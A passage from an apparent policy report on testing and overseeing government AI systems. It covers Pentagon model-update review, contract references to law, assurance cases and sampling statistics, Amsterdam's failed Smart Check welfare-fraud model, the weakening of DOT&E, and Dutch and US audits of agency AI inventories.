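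The order makes sense because newer models are often more capable and may make fewer mistakes, so an analyst using a year-old model may miss something they would have caught with the current one. In Vincent, Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, because the leading supplier changes so often.

Suppose the invented coast guard's full test has 3,000 cases; detecting rarer errors would take more. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each result, the review takes 500 hours. Three full-time reviewers, working 120 hours a week between them, would need about 29 days. That would leave about one of the 30 days to install the model, investigate failures and ask the supplier to correct them.

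Keeping several models available makes the problem worse. If the coast guard kept three suppliers' models ready for use and all three released new versions in the same month, a full retest would take 1,500 hours, or about 88 days for the same three reviewers. Finishing within 29 days would take nine reviewers. The coast guard could hire more, but the experts who can judge a boarding decision are often officers it needs on watch.

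The Pentagon's record so far suggests that the 30-day limit is hard to meet. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available on GenAI.mil in April 2026, "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, as Karen Dahut, the head of Google Public Sector, told Nextgov/FCW. Eight weeks is nearly twice the limit. Defence staff had already used a preview version for several weeks, so the delay was shorter if a preview counts as deployment.

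ChatGPT took much longer to arrive. In December 2025 officials said it would soon join GenAI.mil. By June, OpenAI expected it to be available in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). Staff got it, along with Grok, on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The approval followed "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A new product should take longer to approve than an update to an existing one, so this case isn't a fair measure of the 30-day order. It does indicate that the demand for speed hadn't removed security testing, at least for unclassified office work.

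In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, offers an explanation for such delays, writing that permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. In the Army, permission for an office network doesn't extend to devices in the field, which need a separate assessment. Courtney points out that the Barrier Removal Board acts only after a project is stuck.

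Pressure to move faster continued in June 2026, when President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). There seems to be no public count of how often the Pentagon meets the 30-day limit. The cases above involve an unclassified platform, so updates on classified networks could be faster or slower.

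### Urgent fixes and the size of a change

Frequent re-review can be dangerous when it delays fixes to known faults. Suppose smugglers discover that the invented coast guard's model gives a low score to any boat that broadcasts the identity of a fishing boat with a clean record. The supplier has a fix ready within two days, but if the coast guard insists on a full retest first, smugglers can use the trick for another 29 days.

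The coast guard can avoid most of this delay by matching the review to the change. Courtney proposes three levels of review for the Pentagon, sorted by how the military will use the model:

- Office tools, such as chatbots and document summaries, would get an automated check within 72 hours.
- Mission support, such as aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review.
- Weapons, targeting and other safety-critical uses would need a full assurance case, a written argument backed by evidence, with no fixed deadline.

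The 15 days cover only one service's review of a model that another service has already certified, so the first certification could take longer. His review levels also depend only on how a system is used, so a spelling correction on a targeting screen would get the heaviest review unless officials also considered how much had changed.

The coast guard could run all 3,000 cases on the old and new versions overnight, compare the results automatically, and send its experts only the cases where the results differ. If 240 cases (8 per cent) differ, reviewing them would take 40 hours of expert time, which three experts could finish in less than two working days. The coast guard could require a full retest when more than 10 per cent of cases differ, or when the update adds a tool or data source that the existing cases don't test.

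Officials shouldn't judge the effect of a change by its description. The compression that Li and colleagues tested is a routine engineering step, yet it cut a small model's compliance with the law of war by more than half. A rule that exempted "technical optimisation" from review would have exempted this compression too.

Small changes can also add up. Five updates that each alter 8 per cent of the results could leave up to 40 per cent of them different from those of the version the coast guard last tested in full, even though each update stays below the 10 per cent limit. The coast guard should compare each new version with the last fully tested one, not just with last month's. Directive 3000.09 has a similar safeguard, which is to compare a modified weapon with the one that officials approved.

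In a real emergency, the coast guard could install the correction at once and review it within a week, as long as it can return to the old version. Canada's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version, which would make that easier. A department can't easily keep a copy of a model that runs only on the supplier's servers, so it would need a contract term that keeps the old version available or a manual process to fall back on, such as the coast guard's patrol list.

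With these arrangements, the objection about safety fixes is a good reason not to require a full retest after every change, but a weak reason to leave any change untested. Even an urgent fix should go through an overnight automated run, because a hurried repair can easily cause a new fault.

### Fixed and moving references to the law

A similar problem arises when a contract limits the government to what the law allows. The contract can use a fixed reference, to the law as it stood when the parties signed, or a moving reference, to the law as it stands when the government uses the system.

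Suppose the invented coast guard's system stores photographs of crews, and the law at signing requires deletion after 30 days. Two years later the legislature changes the period. The two kinds of contract then work out as follows:

| New law | Contract with a fixed reference | Contract with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after a year | The coast guard must still delete after 30 days | The coast guard may keep photographs for a year |
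| Deletion after a week | The contract allows 30 days, but the law requires a week | The contract and the law both require a week |

If the law becomes stricter, the coast guard must obey it even when the contract refers to a fixed, older version. But if the coast guard kept photographs for 20 days, which the older version allowed and the new one did not, the supplier would have no complaint under the contract. If the law becomes looser, a fixed reference lets the supplier hold the government to a limit that elected legislators have removed. A fixed reference can also become impractical, because a contract tied to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 could oblige staff to follow a document that the Pentagon had replaced and no longer taught them.

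A moving reference stays current, but it lets the government loosen the limit without the supplier's agreement. This matters more when the reference is to agency policy than to legislation, because an agency can rewrite its own policy with a memo, while a legislature normally has to debate a bill and vote in public. A supplier that agrees to "as department policy allows" accepts a limit its customer can remove, which is why the undated references in OpenAI's published clauses matter.

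A reasonable compromise would use moving references for statutes and fixed ones for the customer's own policies. If the coast guard changed a policy named in the contract, the parties could have 60 days to agree on new wording, with the stricter version applying until they did. The government might object that this would let the supplier delay a policy the government needs urgently. An emergency exception would answer that objection if it expired after a set period and the coast guard had to notify the supplier of each use.

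### Changes in suppliers' military policies

Suppliers also change their rules. The Intercept recounts that OpenAI explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024 and that Google dropped a similar pledge in 2025. Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven. It promised not to pursue weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms.

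OpenAI said in January 2024 that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The new policy still prohibited using its products to develop weapons or harm people. The cybersecurity work is a fair reason for narrowing a ban that could have covered defensive software, although a specific exception would also have allowed such software.

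Google cited international competition. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in February 2025 that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. This is a reason to work with democratic governments, but a company could do that and still refuse to build weapons. Both companies also had a commercial reason to change, and by July 2025 both had Pentagon agreements. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive but doesn't prove it.

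A supplier's policy is therefore a poor substitute for a commissioning body's own rule. If the invented coast guard relied on its supplier's ban on phone tracking to protect fishermen, the protection could disappear when the supplier revised a web page. To make the ban last, the coast guard would have to adopt it as its own operating constraint. A supplier could also leave watch officers without a system by forbidding all law enforcement work, so the contract should fix the version of the usage policy that applies and require, say, six months' notice before a stricter one takes effect.

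## Testing compliance before the system is used

A project can comply with its ethical rules in three senses. The team may have followed the process the rules set out, the finished system may meet its requirements, or the system may achieve the purpose of the principle behind the rules. Following the process does not guarantee that the system will meet its requirements, and meeting them does not guarantee that it will achieve that purpose.

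Suppose the integrator on the invented coast guard project completes every worksheet on bias. This shows only that it followed the process. A trial then finds that patrols search the boats of 24 innocent fishing crews a day, which is 0.6 per cent of the 4,000 fishing boats, compared with 0.5 per cent of other vessels. The ratio of the two rates is 1.2, within the requirement's limit of 1.25, but few people would call the result equitable. Of the 24 boats, 12 come from one harbour with a fleet of 400, so a boat from that harbour has a 3 per cent chance of a needless search each day, nine times the chance for the rest of the fishing fleet.

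### Assurance cases

An assurance case, which Courtney calls the gold standard for approving military AI, connects test results to a claim about how a system performs in a stated setting. This is a short one for the coast guard's cap, after a second invented trial in which patrols boarded every flagged vessel for 30 days:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In home waters, with the current model, the system wrongly flags fishing boats at no more than 1.25 times the rate for other vessels. |
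| Argument | The rate in a trial under normal conditions is a fair guide to the rate in use, if the trial is long enough to rule out luck. |
| Evidence | The system wrongly flagged 690 of 120,000 fishing boats scored and 900 of 180,000 other vessels. The ratio is 1.15, and with 95 per cent confidence the true ratio is no higher than 1.25. |
| Assumptions | Each flag is independent of the others, the mix of vessels stays the same, and patrols record correctly which vessels are clean. |

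The trial has to last a month because chance has a large effect on small counts. In a single day, the system might wrongly flag 23 fishing boats and 30 other vessels, which also gives a ratio of 1.15, but the true ratio could be as high as 1.8. After ten days, the upper limit would still be 1.33.

A reviewer should examine the assumptions most closely. The same boats leave harbour every morning, and a boat that looks suspicious on Monday probably looks suspicious on Tuesday. If the system flagged each boat on five days, the 690 flags would represent only 138 fishing boats. The upper limit would rise to about 1.39, and the case would fail even though the recorded figures hadn't changed. The case also wouldn't expose the problem at the harbour with 400 boats, because it includes no claim about harbours.

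Courtney found that each US military service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough, including sample sizes and acceptable statistical methods. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to read the Air Force's case. They would be right to repeat some tests, since a turbine at sea works in different conditions. But without a common standard, one service could approve a system on evidence that another would reject.

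### How many clean tests are enough

Some requirements allow no failures. The coast guard's system must never flag a boat solely for a missing transponder signal where the law doesn't require a transponder. A tester can take the record of a boat that the system didn't flag, delete the signal and run the record through the system again. If the system now flags the boat, it has failed.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Showing at this confidence level that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean tests, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

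Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could affect four fishing boats a day. To show that the rate is below one boat a week, or 1 in 28,000, the coast guard would need 84,000 tests without a failure. A computer can run and mark these tests overnight. If an expert had to spend ten minutes judging each result, three full-time reviewers would need more than two years.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 tests in all to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. If engineers repair the fault instead, the count should start again, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

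The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they often don't. Testers tend to use old records, which may come from one season or from places already patrolled. Courtney cites a Pentagon manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, since a model can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. People also adapt to the system, and a smuggler looking for the one trick in 10,000 that fools it won't choose tricks at random, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against him.

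### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model about as carefully as any public body has, but the model still behaved differently in use than in testing. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* has the detailed figures.

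The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was to take over the choice, with fewer investigations, a higher share that found errors, and less bias. The city adopted a long list of safeguards:

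- It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, with 15 inputs. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.
- It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and listed the model in a public register.
- It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved.
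- It tested the model for bias, and tested its own caseworkers too, which few agencies do.
- It planned training and work instructions so that staff wouldn't trust the model too readily.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Their comments led the city to drop age and use fewer inputs. Even so, in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

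#### The choice of a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

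The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The coast guard also divides wrong flags by the whole group, which is harmless there because nearly every vessel is clean. In the Amsterdam figures, about half of the applicants did warrant an investigation, so the choice mattered. Non-Dutch applicants were 29 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, but 70 per cent more likely among people who had done nothing wrong. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

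No correction could have removed all of these gaps. In an invented example, a model checks two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 100 faulty applications in the first group and 300 in the second. It flags 80 per cent of faulty applications and 10 per cent of sound ones in both groups, so innocent people face the same risk of being flagged in either. But 90 of the 170 flags in the first group are wrong (53 per cent), compared with 70 of 310 in the second (23 per cent). To make those shares equal, the model would have to flag innocent people in the two groups at different rates.

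#### Before and after the correction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly picked out women and Dutch nationals more often.

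The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse among the other applications. The gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the model became less fair to full-time parents, whose results the city hadn't checked.

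#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the middle of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

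The training data is part of the explanation. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A cut-off score that worked on the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

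Chance may have contributed to the 22 per cent gap between the two groups. By a rough calculation that assumes groups of equal size, the model would have had to wrongly flag about 300 of the 1,600 applicants for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Lighthouse Reports' methodology gives no margin of error. The two accounts also differ on the comparison with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center version, a human also reviewed each pilot application, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

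Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. He conceded the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's entry on the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page now lists the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice and chooses cases better than staff.

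#### Two readings of the failure

On one reading, Amsterdam's safeguards worked, because the city checked for unwanted results in a small pilot, found them and stopped before using the model on every applicant. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model singled out vulnerable groups. Most of Amsterdam's safeguards, however, had supported approval, including the consultants' advice and the bias test on old applications. The city stopped the project because of the results it measured in live use, so another city that copied the assessments but skipped the pilot would have deployed the model.

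The other reading is that the project could never have succeeded. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to, say, migrant women, and then to migrant women in certain postcodes. The result for parents, a group nobody had checked, fits his warning. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination is almost impossible to prevent completely, partly because nobody can establish it until it has happened.

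One failed pilot with a badly set cut-off can't prove that no such model could be fair. The same objection applies to caseworkers, because when the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased. It has postponed a promised report on that bias several times. The evidence favours the first reading, though the credit belongs to the pilot rather than the paperwork. The Participation Council's objection doesn't depend on any test result. Whether a city should score every applicant to find the 3 per cent who commit fraud is a question of principle, which Amsterdam could have settled before paying for a bias test.

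### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Pentagon's research agency is looking for a more general way to measure ethical performance. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme aims to quantify how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. Both measures are needed because a drone can follow the rules more easily over an empty desert than over a crowded port.

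DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values into parts, find ways to evaluate and quantify each one, and build a prototype evaluation system. ExecutiveGov reports that the benchmarks are meant for military testers. One contract, worth $8 million, went to the company CoVar, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Another went to researchers at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales.

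There seem to be no published results yet. A working benchmark would let a commissioning body compare two systems on the same scenarios, which worksheets can't do. But people have to decide which action is right in each scenario, and a high score would show only that the system agreed with their decisions on those scenarios. The score would be evidence that the system meets a requirement, but people could still argue about whether the requirement serves the principle.

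### Who does the testing

The people who build or order a system usually test it first, and they want it to pass. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that outsiders have evaluated comparatively few of the AI systems that governments use for employment and welfare. In Amsterdam, privacy law stopped the city from handing over applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports wrote its own tests, and officials ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city not to invent the numbers. It saw no sign that the city had done so, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

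The United States has had an independent weapons tester since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation after scandals over weapons that failed. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that the office approves the test plans of the programmes it oversees and confirms that the tests took place. Because it oversees weapon programmes, most of the defence department's chatbots and office tools probably fall outside its remit, but it did issue the manual on testing AI-enabled systems that Courtney cites.

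#### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth reduced the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, most of the roughly $350 million that the office received in 2025, according to *Test subject*. The Pentagon said in a press release that the change would return the office to its legal role as an overseer and show greater trust in the military services.

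Former officials quoted in *Test subject* agreed that weapons testing needed reform. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, objected to the loss of "maybe 250 testers who are the cream of the crop", evidently counting contractors as well as staff.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and had lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach the troops with faults that nobody had documented. They had an interest in saying so, but the staffing figures support them:

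| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These are totals from the tables in GAO's report. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. There are now nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about three, even with the shorter list and the partial recovery in staffing.

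Staff also feared that the services would avoid some tests by using a faster procurement route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts using this route, according to a letter to Hegseth from critics in Congress, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published that August. The signatories also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports, which had let outsiders see which weapons had failed their tests, had disappeared from its website by the end of July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also covers the removal. In the 2026 defence act, Congress required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the signatories argue that the department hasn't complied.

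#### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo lists testing among the "blockers" that the Barrier Removal Board can waive, unless a statute requires it. He expects quick feedback from operators to reveal faults. Amsterdam's live pilot gives this some support, since it found problems that earlier tests had missed. But the city limited its pilot, measured the results and was prepared to stop. If a system is fielded without those conditions, the failures that would have happened in testing happen during missions instead.

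In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say they think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May 2026 the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators stop using a tool when it fails in ways nobody warned them about.

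The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security made assurance one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum neither specified which office should do that work nor directed any money to it.

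## Checking compliance while the system is in use

Once a system is in service, the evidence of compliance has to come from its daily use. Suppose the invented coast guard lets analysts look up boat owners in a register, but only for an open smuggling case. One analyst looks up her former husband. Several kinds of evidence might reveal this, and each has gaps:

| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
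|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Who searched for whom, and when | Her reason, and anything she copied into a spreadsheet |
| Sampled review | Whether a case file supports the searches a reviewer picks | The searches nobody picks, usually the great majority |
| Incident reports | A breach that a colleague noticed and reported | Whatever staff overlook or would rather not admit |
| Complaints | The former husband's side, if he finds out | Harm to people who don't know a system was involved |
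| Inspectors | Habits on the watch floor, such as shared passwords | Habits that stop while the inspectors are there |
| Auditors | Whether anyone was checking the searches at all | Anything that happens after the audit |
| Public registers | That the system exists, and its stated purpose | Any particular use of it |
| Whistleblowers | Motives and concealment, such as an order to invent case numbers | Whatever everyone involved keeps quiet about |

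The checks in most of the other sources depend on logs, but US agencies don't have to keep every record of AI use. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes guidance that the National Archives issued in August. Agencies should keep AI material that they rely on for decisions, use for official business or pass to others. They needn't keep material made for "personal convenience", such as query results that nobody used, and each agency mostly decides what counts. This saves storage, but an agency could easily decide not to keep the analyst's search, because it led to no official action. The coast guard would need its own rule that the system keeps a record of every lookup.

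Incident reports are useful only if someone can link those that share a cause. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a legally independent internal watchdog, examined two general chat tools that hospital staff use to draft clinical notes and summarise care. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the VA had no label for notes written with AI and no AI category in its system for reporting medical errors. If a chat tool regularly left one drug out of its summaries, each omission would look like a mistake by a different doctor. The VA has since begun work on reporting AI-related events.

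Complaints have a different weakness, because the people affected may not know that an AI system was involved. A fisherman knows that a patrol searched his boat, but not that a score sent it there. Officials can also ignore the complaints they receive. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the treatment of people accused of benefit fraud found that the National Ombudsman, the association of municipalities and the Council of State had all pointed out problems with the benefits law. The government "failed to take these problems" seriously, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). Those warnings concerned a law, not an AI system, but a complaints office for AI would be just as powerless if nobody had to act on the complaints.

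### How many records to sample

Few agencies have the staff to check everything. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Agencies usually review a random sample instead, and people tend to overestimate what a small sample can reveal.

Suppose the coast guard's analysts make 60,000 lookups a month and 60 of those lookups, or 1 in 1,000, break the rule. If the reviewer checks 500 randomly chosen records, the chance that all of them are proper is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In most months she would find no breach, and might report that analysts were keeping the rule.

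| Records reviewed | Chance of finding at least one breach | Hours of work at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3 |
| 500 | 39% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 100 |

If a check of 500 records finds no improper lookups, the 3/n rule puts the improper share of all lookups below about 0.6 per cent (3/500), which could still mean up to 360 a month.

These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every breach in the records she checks. If the analyst typed in a plausible case number, her search for her former husband looks like any other. A reviewer who recognises only half of the breaches has a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one in 500 records, and must check about 6,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

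She has a better chance of finding a breach if she samples records where breaches are likely. Suppose 6,000 of the lookups took place late at night or concerned someone in the analyst's home town, and half of the breaches are among them. The rate in that group is 1 in 200, so a sample of 500 would include at least one breach 92 per cent of the time. But this sample can't be used to estimate the overall rate, and analysts who learn the criteria will make improper lookups that don't meet them. The coast guard should therefore spend part of the review time on records chosen at random from all lookups.

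Sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious harm. If one lookup a month leads to such harm, even a sample of 3,000 lookups has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. Someone has to review every event of that kind, such as a strike that kills civilians.

### Two Dutch audits

The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so in 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one with the help of many public bodies. It then tested nine algorithms the government was using, chosen for their effect on citizens, their risk and their variety. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the requirements.

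The three algorithms that passed decided whether drivers were medically fit, matched traffic fines to number plates and checked benefit payments. The police hadn't checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office for identity data couldn't verify for itself that its algorithm assessed passport photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This undermines most other checks, including logs of searches, which are of little use if nobody knows who can log in.

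The Netherlands Court of Audit had looked for risky algorithms, so the share that failed, six out of nine, can't be applied to the whole government. The minister responsible for digital policy acted at once, but the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It also warned that switching off an algorithm carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank dropped one, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

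Two years later the court did a broader but less detailed study, asking 70 government organisations about all their AI. They reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experimental, 141 had ended and 120 were in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that for 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal.

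Only 5 per cent of the systems, about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. Experiments and discontinued systems may not belong there, but even if all 22 were in regular use, they would make up less than a fifth of the systems in regular use. The survey relied on organisations' own reports, so it would have missed systems they had forgotten or didn't regard as AI.

### American plans and inventories

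*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), an outside review by Stanford University's institute for AI (HAI), looked for evidence that US agencies had met each requirement in two presidential orders and one law on AI. Only 12 per cent of the agencies covered by one of the orders had published the AI plan it required.

Agencies later complied much better with a 2024 memo. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) searched public information on 266 agencies and found that 86 per cent of the large ones had published a compliance plan or a written statement about their AI use. But of the 42 agencies with a full plan, only 14 mentioned setting up safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how these worked. These plans describe only what agencies intend to do, and the Stanford researchers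 could not see whether staff followed them.

The same researchers checked the White House's claims about carrying out a 2023 order on AI against public evidence. At the first deadline, officials claimed to have completed 21 requirements, and Stanford HAI could confirm completion or substantial progress on 19. In a later check, it found no conclusive evidence for nine of 69 claims. Agencies may have done that work without publishing it, so the missing evidence does not show that the claims were false.

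Auditors with legal access can find things that outsiders can't. In March 2026 GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in its internal inventory. The IRS could keep 65 of them out of public reports because they were sensitive or research, so the public list could cover fewer than half. GAO also interviewed officials about tools that might be missing from the internal inventory, and learned of several that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The IRS took more than two and a half years to add another system, for spotting employees who might be a threat, to the inventory.

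The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. In September its inspector general found an eighth, a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told him that the project wasn't "high-impact", a category that requires extra safeguards, though it could flag a borrower as a possible fraudster. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that he disagreed and that the agency accepted all six of his recommendations.

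An audit can also show that an agency is relying on the suppliers it is supposed to check. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) praised the department's progress on AI but listed 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). One concern was that the department approved commercial AI tools largely on the basis of the suppliers' own assessments, as Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* explains.

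### After the April 2026 deadline

US civilian agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum practices in M-25-21, the White House budget office's memo, to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and read the inventories they had posted. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found a wide range:

- The VA filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
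- The Department of Labor said it had no high-impact use that broke the rules. It listed only one, a tool that removes personal details from documents.
- NASA also had only one, but its independent review was incomplete and its monitoring was still being developed.
- The State Department's two entries contained nothing about how people could appeal.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified uses as not high-impact. Energy's were two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory.
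- DHS and the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. DHS uses an app called Mobile Fortify, with which agents photograph people and identify them from a database.

Most of this evidence is about paperwork. An official can fill in a "monitoring" field even if nobody is monitoring the system.

Reclassification deserves more suspicion than it gets, because it removes every duty at once and is decided by the agency that would otherwise have to carry out those duties. That gives the agency an incentive to call its systems low-risk, which the Dutch court also noticed. At the VA, a tool made for writing clinical notes counted as high-impact, while the chat tools that staff used for much the same task did not. The VA's leaders compared those to search engines.

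Guidance can make it easier for agencies to classify an AI use as not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that where the memo presumes a use is high-impact, an agency can overcome the presumption by sending written reasons to its own chief AI officer. Some reclassifications are surely correct, since an assistant that drafts office emails isn't used to make decisions about anyone. If agencies published their written reasons, outsiders could tell which reclassifications were correct.

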